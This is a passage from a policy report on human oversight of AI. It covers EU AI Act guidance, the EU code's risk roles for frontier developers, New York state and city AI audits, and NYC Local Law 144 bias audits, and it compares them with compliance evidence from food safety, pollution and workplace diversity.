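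AESIA restricts the forced-error mode to test environments because a false output in live use could cause a real error, such as a patient receiving the wrong dose. The restriction is sensible, but the test may overstate how well overseers catch errors, since they are likely to be more alert in an exercise than at the end of a normal shift.

The guideline ends with a list of 32 documents. The provider writes 20 of them, the deployer writes 11, and both contribute to one. Twenty-four of the documents cover eight topics, with three for each topic: a list of requirements from the deployer, a manual from the provider and another manual for the monitoring screen. One document describes how the forced-error mode works, but the list includes no record of the results of using it, so a company could hold all 32 documents without having a figure for how many errors its staff caught.

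### What gets lost between provider and deployer

The bank's recruiters depend on information that passes through two other companies. The language model's developer knows most about how the model behaves, but may keep some of that secret. The software company knows how it connected the model to the scoring and shortlisting steps, while the recruiters see a ranking and a set of instructions.

Punzi and colleagues argue that gaps in this chain can keep the software company from collecting the evidence it needs to show compliance, even though it is legally responsible for the finished system. The deployer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. How easily a system can be checked also depends on its technology. Older screening programs count weighted keywords, so it is fairly easy to see why a CV scored well, but they miss much of its meaning. Programs built on language models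 handle meaning better but are harder to audit.

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models addresses part of this problem. A company that signs its transparency chapter has to give companies that build on its model the information they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations. It has to answer their requests within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, but it may protect trade secrets. This commitment is to the software company, not the bank, so if a recruiter asks why the rankings changed after an update, the question has to go to the software company and perhaps on to the model's maker. The bank may have rejected the applicants by the time it gets an answer.

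Practitioners describe similar problems. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) held structured one-hour interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whose employers ranged from a firm with 10 to 50 staff to one with more than 100,000. Ten said they had to put blind faith in other companies' compliance. Eleven described too much reliance on good faith and assumptions, and two said auditors faced financial pressure to sign off.

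The researchers found these people through their own professional networks. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, and none was a machine learning engineer. The counts therefore show which problems experienced staff talk about, but not what share of companies have them. Even so, blind faith fits poorly with AESIA's advice, which makes the deployer responsible for testing what it buys.

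### Who gets the job

In both Spanish examples, a doctor or public official who already does the work also makes the final check. They know the cases well, but the new duty competes for time with the rest of their job, and AESIA sets no minimum time for it.

Responsibility is often less clear the further a role is from individual cases. In the interviews by McCormack and colleagues, ten of the 15 interviewees wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments working in silos with gaps in communication. At the bank, compliance staff might know the legal duties and recruiters might know which rankings look odd, without either group telling the other. Three interviewees mentioned an AI council or steering committee, which could connect the two groups. Three regarded the provider or product developer as accountable for the system, which could leave nobody at the deployer feeling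 responsible for a failure.

Some organisations create a central post. New York State appointed its first chief AI officer, the data scientist Shreya Amin, in early 2025. According to GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, Amin's work includes building a governance framework and training state agencies. A central officer can set rules for every agency but can't check each licence application or prison phone call.

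A central office also needs enough staff, which its place on an organisation chart doesn't guarantee. In 2022, the Pentagon assigned one of its offices to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. A federal audit found that the office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

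*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than focusing on the person in the loop. This makes sense for a system that screens thousands of payments a minute, since nobody could check them all. An accountable executive has a reason to pay for better monitoring or a safer system. But accountability doesn't enable the executive to notice a failure, so the organisation still needs someone who can do so.

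### What auditors found in New York

In April 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits state government, published an audit of AI at four agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2024. It found failures at almost every step from inventory to review.

New York State's eight-page AI policy had two sentences on managing bias. More than a year after releasing the policy, the state's technology office had no inventory of the AI systems agencies were using. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) quotes the Comptroller's complaint that the policy left agencies free to decide what counted as responsible use.

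Once an agency decides that a system is not AI, it has no reason under the policy to assign anyone to oversee it, however good its oversight rules are. The Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined otherwise, GovTech reports. The department disputed some of the audit's findings but agreed to move forward on the proposed changes.

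*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that a corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls without a formal plan to reduce bias or measure the system's error rate. The vendor claimed to have dealt with bias, but the auditors could not verify whether its efforts worked. A false alarm could lead to an unjustified investigation of a prisoner. Without an error rate, the department could not know how often its staff needed to distrust the system or whether they distrusted it often enough.

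The Office for the Aging had given older people a voice-activated AI companion to reduce loneliness, with no internal review process and no data protections in the contract. None of the four agencies had formal requirements for human oversight, and none had trained staff on the risks of AI or periodically reviewed accuracy or fairness. Only Motor Vehicles had a policy requiring reviews, but it had no specific procedures for enforcing it.

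New York City has had longer to respond to criticism. The Comptroller first audited AI governance at city agencies, including the police and the Department of Education, in 2023. A follow-up published on 27 August 2026 found that the city had implemented each of the three recommendations only partially. According to Smart Cities Dive, the unfinished work includes requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for data quality, and monitoring of accuracy and bias. The city's risk-assessment process was still in development in April 2026.

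New York City had set up a steering committee, written definitions of AI and published preliminary guidance on generative AI. But agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*. An agency that fails to recognise a tool as AI could therefore leave it out of the inventory without anyone noticing. The city pointed out that its March annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The record could reflect better reporting, more use of AI or both.

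A new law also required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate tools and handle complaints from the public. City Hall said in the summer that it had budgeted six positions, but it had announced nothing further about the office's work.

The audits found that several agencies had not adopted the structures that good oversight would need, which is a more basic problem than symbolic compliance. However, the audits covered only a few agencies in one state. They examined policies, training and reviews but did not measure how many errors staff caught, so they can't show whether an agency with complete paperwork would have caught more.

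### Frontier developers

The companies that make the most capable AI models need people who can stop a release as well as people who can correct individual outputs. The safety and security chapter of the EU code applies to models with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. Under Commitment 8, signatories agree to divide the management of these risks into four responsibilities. A large company counts as fulfilling this part of the code if it adopts the arrangement shown in the table and that arrangement is appropriate for its risks.

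| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Support and check the risk process, including by carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
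| Assurance | Tell the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside auditors where appropriate |

Suppose tests before a release suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The head of research is responsible for managing the risk but also wants to release the model. The chief risk officer has no product to launch and can challenge the risk assessment. Internal audit can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, and the board committee can question all three.

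The separation protects the risk officer's judgment, but Commitment 8 does not give that officer a veto. It requires the signatory to provide staff, money, information and computing power appropriate to the risks, but sets no minimum for any of them. A risk officer with two analysts might fit the role's description but be unable to examine a model before its launch date.

Commitment 8 also calls for a healthy risk culture, and some of its suggested indicators go beyond paperwork. They include an anonymous survey showing that staff feel able to raise concerns and understand the company's safety framework, and evidence that people use the internal reporting channels and that the company acts on their reports. These indicators give some evidence of whether bad news reaches the people in charge, but they still don't test whether the company can contain a dangerous model.

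Lawyers and companies may disagree about how much of this is required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the code is voluntary. A company can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that it does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does.

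The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it considers most in need of clarification. Its interpretation is based on the text's wording, legal context and purpose, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It then recommends what companies should do first and provides a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities. The report can help a company decide whom to appoint, but as a legal analysis it provides no evidence that companies with these roles handle risks better.

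*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies and found that many had not documented such roles. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on involving internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could have had a capable risk officer whom its framework didn't mention. Companies may also have revised their frameworks since.

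Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who could make the final decision on major steps such as pausing development, or veto them. Phrases like "may consider" left companies free to do nothing. Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk. A regulator may therefore know that a company has named a risk officer, but not what happens when that officer objects to a release.

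## When have compliance duties changed performance in other fields?

Employers, food processors and chemical companies had to write plans, name a responsible person, train staff and keep records long before AI laws such as the AI Act imposed similar duties. Researchers have compared the measures these organisations adopted with later changes in pollution, injuries and promotions. Some duties were associated with large improvements and others with none. Four accounts of how organisations respond to rules help to explain the difference.

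### Why compliance and performance can come apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that an organisation with the departments and procedures outsiders expect finds it easier to win resources and trust, whether or not these improve the work. Because the expected structures are general, they often conflict with the particular demands of daily tasks. The organisation can respond by "decoupling" the two, keeping the formal structure while staff work in whatever way the job demands. It also keeps inspection to a minimum, because inspectors would expose the gap. Managers, staff and outsiders carry on by assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

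Decoupling, where formal rules have little effect on daily work, is most likely when outsiders can't easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast firms whose buyers can evaluate the output with schools and government agencies, whose results are hard to judge. AI oversight is closer to the schools, because readers can tell little from a finished report about how it was reviewed.

Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations in one field will have similar structures but very different practices. It would count against their account if hospitals that adopted an AI oversight policy under outside pressure then all reviewed scans as the policy described, or tried to measure their own error rates. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are effective overall, and they think shared good faith may lead staff to make things work informally.

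The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied these ideas to American employment law. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination without specifying how employers should comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. As these became common, lawyers and judges began to treat them as evidence of compliance, even when nothing showed that they prevented discrimination. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what the law means. Her account would be wrong if judges checked whether a policy worked before relying on it, or if merely having a policy did not affect who won in court.

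*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded each time a judge used a workplace structure as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it was adequate. This became more common over the period. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample and found that each structure a judge accepted unexamined was associated with about two-thirds lower odds that the employee would win anything. The reduction was almost as large as for a structure the judge had examined and found adequate.

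In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee complained of harassment by her supervisor. The company's policy did not protect her from retaliation and required her to report the harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Judges may sometimes decide a case first and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues can't rule this out from written opinions, but the link also held when they compared opinions by the same judge. The study shows what courts accept as compliance but doesn't measure how much discrimination took place.

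The same process could happen with the AI Act, because phrases such as "necessary competence" are open to interpretation. If most banks respond with the same half-day course and role description, regulators may come to believe that this is what the law requires. The presumption of conformity attached to harmonised standards makes this easier.

Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes a related problem with inspection itself. Auditors often can't check the work directly, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation then has a reason to produce whatever makes that system easy to audit, such as signatures, minutes and logs. Auditing becomes a ritual when it reassures people without informing them about the quality of the work. Audit results that predicted performance measured by someone else would suggest that the audits were more than a ritual,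 for example if hospitals with clean audits of their AI oversight also caught more seeded errors. However, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) concludes that auditing is not inherently harmful to an organisation's values and may add value.

In all three accounts, the problem is a structure with little connection to the work. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, add the case in which staff follow a rule faithfully but it still doesn't serve its purpose. They call this a gap between means and ends. Suppose a bank requires recruiters to read every CV that its program ranks near the bottom. If the recruiters skip the reading, practice doesn't match policy. The gap is between means and ends if they read every CV but automation bias leads them to agree with the program anyway.

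An inspector could catch the skipped reading by watching the recruiters or checking logs. Finding the second failure requires measuring how many good applicants the recruiters rescue. Research on corporate social responsibility faces the same difficulty, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for researchers to study what companies' programmes do for society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out. If organisations that followed a rule more closely also got better results, that would count against a gap between means and ends.

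### Laws that require a plan

The AI Act's duties on deployers are a form of management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer named and analysed in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can prescribe equipment or steps, set a result that a firm must achieve, or, in management-based regulation, require the firm to plan and manage the risk itself. The table gives an example of each approach and an equivalent for AI oversight.

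| Type of rule | Food safety example | Equivalent for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based: prescribes equipment or steps | Cook the product at a set temperature | Two people confirm each biometric match |
| Performance-based: sets a result | Keep Salmonella below a limit | Overseers catch a set share of wrong outputs |
| Management-based: requires planning and control | Identify hazards and control them at chosen points | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes risky |

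Food safety rules are an example of the third type. Under HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a processor lists what could go wrong at each stage of production and finds the points where it can control each hazard. For each point, it sets a limit, decides how often to check that the limit is being met, and plans what to do when a check fails. The corrective action must include finding the cause and preventing a repeat. The regulator does not choose the limits, but it can inspect the plan and the records.

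Coglianese and Lazer think this approach makes most sense when results are hard to measure and firms differ too much for a single technical rule. Both conditions hold for AI oversight, because it is hard to measure how often overseers catch failures, and a hospital and a bank need different checks. A firm also knows its own processes better than an inspector does, and a duty to look for hazards may lead it to improvements it would not otherwise have thought worth looking for.

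The firm's better knowledge also makes it easier to evade the rules. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm has little reason to list a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice, especially if fixing it would be expensive. In the early years of HACCP, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of these inspections the line wasn't running, so the inspector could only review paperwork.

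How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a plant has installed a refrigerator. But a firm may clean its work surfaces only when an inspector is there, so checking routines like this may require someone on site almost all the time. American meat plants have government inspectors on site continuously. Their regulator also adds performance standards for E. coli and Salmonella to the planning rules. It can't rely on tests alone, because it can sample only some of the meat and producers sometimes have to ship before the results arrive.

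### What happened to pollution, safety and sales

Fewer studies have measured the outcomes of these rules than their popularity would suggest. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted that there were relatively few empirical studies and that hardly anyone had tried to combine their results.

In the 1990s, 14 US states had laws that required plants using toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce pollution. In one of the best tests of such duties, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in toxic releases in those states with changes elsewhere. Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by roughly 30% more than comparable plants, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. The effect faded about six years after a state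 adopted its law.

This is evidence that required planning can change what firms do, even though some of the laws were weak. Massachusetts required a state-authorised planner to certify each plan but, as Coglianese and Lazer note, did not require firms to carry out the plans or make them public. One explanation is that firms found savings once they had to look, since a plant that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it. A bank that makes its reviewers slow down gets no such saving, at least until a bad decision becomes expensive.

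The comparison is limited because states chose whether to pass these laws, so those that did may have differed in other ways, and because plants reported their own releases. But plants in every state had to report to the same federal inventory, which made their pollution visible to managers, neighbours and regulators. Public reporting alone therefore doesn't explain why plants under the planning laws did better, though planning might have achieved less without that reporting.

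The chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, went less well. The American industry's trade association launched it after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes of management practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tracked companies from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. During those years the programme had no outside certification and no serious penalties for breaking promises, so a company could gain the reputation of membership without following the codes.

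That result is about toxic releases and may not hold for everything the programme covered. Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members polluted more than comparable non-members but had fewer industrial accidents. Companies may have followed the codes where doing so protected them, since an accident can destroy a company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on its neighbours.

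Outside inspection seems to make organisations more likely to keep their compliance commitments. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the environmental regulator. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

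The last finding is awkward for regulators because the organisations that most need to improve are the least likely to do so on their own. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it. Their result on threats may not apply directly to the AI Act, though, because the facilities they studied volunteered and the Act's duties will be compulsory.

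The effects of certified management systems are harder to judge. ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, requires a company to define its procedures, keep records and correct problems, and an outside auditor certifies that it does so. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 California companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

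These benefits are real, but they don't show that the procedures improved the work. Many customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate can bring in sales by itself. Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations with the expected structures will survive more often, whether or not those structures work. Better-run companies may also have been keener to seek certification. A provider with a certified quality system for AI may likewise win more contracts without its customers' overseers catching any more errors.

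### Assigned responsibility compared with training

AI laws require organisations to train people and to give people responsibility. The best evidence on which of these has more effect comes from workplace diversity. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Employers had to send the federal government regular counts of their staff by race, sex and type of job. The researchers combined these counts with a survey of when each workplace had adopted each diversity measure, and looked at how the make-up of management changed afterwards.

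The study compared three approaches to workplace diversity. The first made somebody responsible for it, through an affirmative action plan, a diversity committee or full-time diversity staff. The second tried to reduce managers' bias, through diversity training or by including diversity in their performance evaluations. The third tried to reduce isolation, through mentoring and networking.

Workplaces made the broadest gains in management diversity when they made somebody responsible for it. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds of a manager being a white woman rose by about 19%, of being a black woman by 27% and of being a black man by 12%. Diversity training and evaluations were the least effective approach, and mentoring and networking had modest effects. These programmes worked better in workplaces that had also made somebody responsible for diversity.

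Training teaches managers about bias and then leaves them to act on what they learned amid their other work. A committee or a full-time officer can keep returning to the problem, ask departments why nothing has changed and notice when a programme has lapsed. This would also explain why training had more effect in organisations that had such a committee or officer.

The study was observational, so employers who set up committees may have cared more about diversity to begin with. Following the same workplaces over time removes only part of that difference. The results also don't show that every named role works. Krieger and colleagues cite research on employers who appointed equal opportunity officers without giving them real authority to change how the organisation behaved. They summarise Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly as finding that the structures that worked held the organisation accountable for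 tangible goals, for example through agreements with federal regulators that set targets and timetables for hiring and promotion.

For AI, this evidence applies best to people who oversee a system across many cases. A head of recruitment responsible for a ranking program can compare months of results, change the rules for recruiters and demand a fix from the provider, much as a diversity committee can work on promotions over several years. The evidence applies less well to a radiologist who has seconds to notice a bleed, because assigning responsibility gives the radiologist a reason to look carefully but doesn't make the bleed easier to see. Diversity training also wasn't meant to teach people to detect errors, so its poor results don't show that practice at spotting wrong AI outputs would fail.

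### How far the conditions carry over to AI

Inspection, assigned responsibility and measured outcomes all appear in the cases where performance improved, but to different degrees. The plants Bennear studied reported their releases and were required to write plans, though often with little enforcement of the plans. In Short and Toffel's study, regulators closely watched the facilities that kept their promises. The most successful employers in Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's study put someone in charge and regularly counted who had become a manager. Responsible Care shows that performance may not improve when companies adopt management codes with no outside check, even if their pollution is on public record. None of these studies varied the three conditions separately, so they can't show which one matters most or whether any is sufficient.

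Measured outcomes are the hardest of the three to transfer to AI oversight. Regulators could count pounds of chemicals and numbers of managers because firms had to report them in a standard form. Deployers do not have to report the share of AI errors their overseers catch. A diversity committee could see that promotions had stalled, but an AI oversight committee that has only override rates could fail to notice for a year that its reviewers were getting worse.

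Careful review will be difficult to inspect because, like keeping work surfaces clean, it is a routine that people can perform well on the day of a visit and badly the rest of the year. Regulators can't station an inspector beside every recruiter. They can use logs as a partial substitute for constant observation, but they can't calculate from them what share of failures reviewers catch.

Seeded errors could help with both problems. Coglianese and Lazer argue for management-based rules partly because results are expensive to measure. If an organisation can measure what share of seeded errors its overseers catch at a reasonable cost, a regulator could keep the flexible planning duties and add a performance standard, as the American meat regulator did with Salmonella. Nuclear power and airport security already test their staff directly.

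Assigned responsibility is the easiest condition to copy on paper, because the AI Act already requires deployers to assign overseers with authority and support. The diversity research gives some reason to expect more from this duty than from the weaker duty to support staff's AI literacy. But the successful employers had people who could see whether the numbers were improving and press for change when they weren't. A bank that names an owner for its hiring program, but gives that person neither error figures nor the power to suspend it, has not reproduced what those employers did.

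## Do mandatory audits and assessments find failures?

In other fields, outside inspection was one of the conditions that accompanied better performance. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, has the longest record of any audit requirement in an AI law. It forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

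### What the bias audit measures

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, of each racial or ethnic group, and of each combination of the two. Suppose the bank's ranking program selects 200 of 1,000 men and 90 of 600 women for interview. The selection rates are 0.20 and 0.15. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by that of the most selected group, so the ratio for women is

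0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The bank could publish its 0.75 and keep using the program without breaking this law, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

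The ratio doesn't show whether a gap arose by chance. If only 20 of 100 men and 9 of 60 women had been selected, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. With the original numbers, chance would produce it only about once in 80 times. The ratio also doesn't show what caused the gap. The program may penalise career breaks, or a smaller share of the women who applied may have had a qualification the job needs.

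For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate.

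An audit also covers only past decisions. Suppose a software update next month makes the program ignore the last page of every long CV. The bank's website would still show 0.75, calculated from older applications. If the fault hurt men and women equally, even next year's ratio might not change. A recruiter would have to notice that good candidates were missing. The required figures don't show whether recruiters catch errors or have the authority to suspend the program.

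According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the city's rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the whole process could compare the tool's shortlist with the recruiters' final choices to show whether the recruiters reduce or widen the gap. It wouldn't show whether they rejected the right recommendations.

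### Why an employer's silence is ambiguous

Few employers have published audits. Groves and colleagues counted 19 in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites for audits and for the notices that candidates should receive. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says they found 14 audit reports (about 5%) and 12 notices (about 4%) among 267 employers.

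By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications. The gap between those figures overstates how many audits are missing, because not all such software scores or selects candidates.

The low numbers look like widespread lawbreaking, but they may not be. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, as DLA Piper describes them, a tool meets this test if the employer does one of three things:

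- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had pointed to

In practice, each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. If the bank has posted nothing, it may have no such program, or it may have one but treat the ranking as a minor factor, in which case it owes no audit. It may have stopped using the program, as some employers did according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Or it may be breaking the law. Someone reading the bank's website can't tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

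Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers may consider it safer to break Local Law 144 than to publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. The published audits may therefore come mostly from employers with favourable figures. In the 13 separate reports the team analysed, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8.

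The coverage rule also lets employers avoid the audit by relying on human oversight. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. That would be reasonable if the managers weighed the evidence for themselves, but automation bias can lead a recruiter to follow a ranking that is officially one factor among many. An employer that claims the exemption doesn't have to test whether this happens, so a tool can escape the audit even when its human oversight is mostly nominal.

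### What the published audits contain

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors about their work under the law. In Gerchick and colleagues' summary, the auditors described trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that bad actors could choose favourable data or comply in ways that defeated its purpose. The same research examined public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool and contributed to the omission of characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy.

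The 116 audits support some of these worries. Three-quarters of them used historical data from real applicants. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so the bank could post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. But employers set their own cut-off scores, so a program might treat men and women similarly at an employer that interviews half its applicants and very differently at one that interviews one in twenty.

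Another 16% of the reports used "test data", which the law permits when there is too little historical data. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually produce ratios near 1 whatever the hiring tool does, so an audit based on them provides no evidence about the tool.

Missing information about applicants causes further trouble, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. If s people in a group were selected out of n who applied, and x further applicants didn't state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

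s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Both limits assume that all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to the group in question. The lower limit assumes they were all rejected, and the upper limit that they were all selected. Suppose 300 of the bank's applicants left the question about sex blank. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 90/900 to 390/900. With the men's rate held at 0.20, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to about 2.2, so readers can conclude very little from the published 0.75.

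In audits that gave the number of applicants whose group was unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, assuming all of those applicants came from one group. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to be true. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors disagreed about how to calculate the impact ratio. It can't exceed 1 if each group is compared with the most selected group, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Many reports also left out facts that an outsider would need to follow up a result. In 86% of the audits the researchers couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, and in 62% they couldn't identify the job it was used for.

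Despite all this, the audits did reveal disparities, with just over half (53%) containing at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much better figures in Wright and colleagues' smaller sample, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%. The low ratios all came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not from comparing men with women overall, which is a good argument for requiring those more detailed comparisons.

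A low ratio should start an investigation, but Local Law 144 doesn't require one. Some companies claimed more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

### What happened when state auditors repeated the city's checks

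Local Law 144 depends on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to notice missing or defective audits. The State Comptroller's office audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in a report published in December 2025, called the enforcement system ineffective.

The state auditors re-examined 32 companies' published bias audits that the department had already reviewed. The department had identified one problem, while the state auditors identified at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. Nobody had fully investigated these possible violations, but if all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department had caught about 6% of them.

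The sample was also favourable because it left out companies that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so has an interest in stronger enforcement. They report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

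The department had a formal workbook for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for technical advice, but its reviewers used neither when deciding whether a company had broken the law. Six months before the Comptroller's report, the department's then commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill that gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

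Mayuga also testified that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. The state auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The shortage of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants are also poorly placed to complain because they can't see the ranking behind a rejection email.

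These two tests were effective because the auditors tried out the controls instead of only reading the department's procedures. They repeated a finished review, which AS 2201 ranks as the best evidence that a control works, and sent known complaints through the hotline to see where the complaints went. The second method closely resembles a seeded-error test.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, technical advice from the city's technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found. An employer that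 wrongly decides it isn't covered and posts nothing could still go unnoticed.

The department has changed in other ways since. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm briefing from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine wants to enforce existing laws against AI companies. These changes address the lack of resources that Mayuga described. Repeating the review with new companies and new test calls would show whether they have made the department better at finding violations.

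### Auditing the tool, the management system or the people

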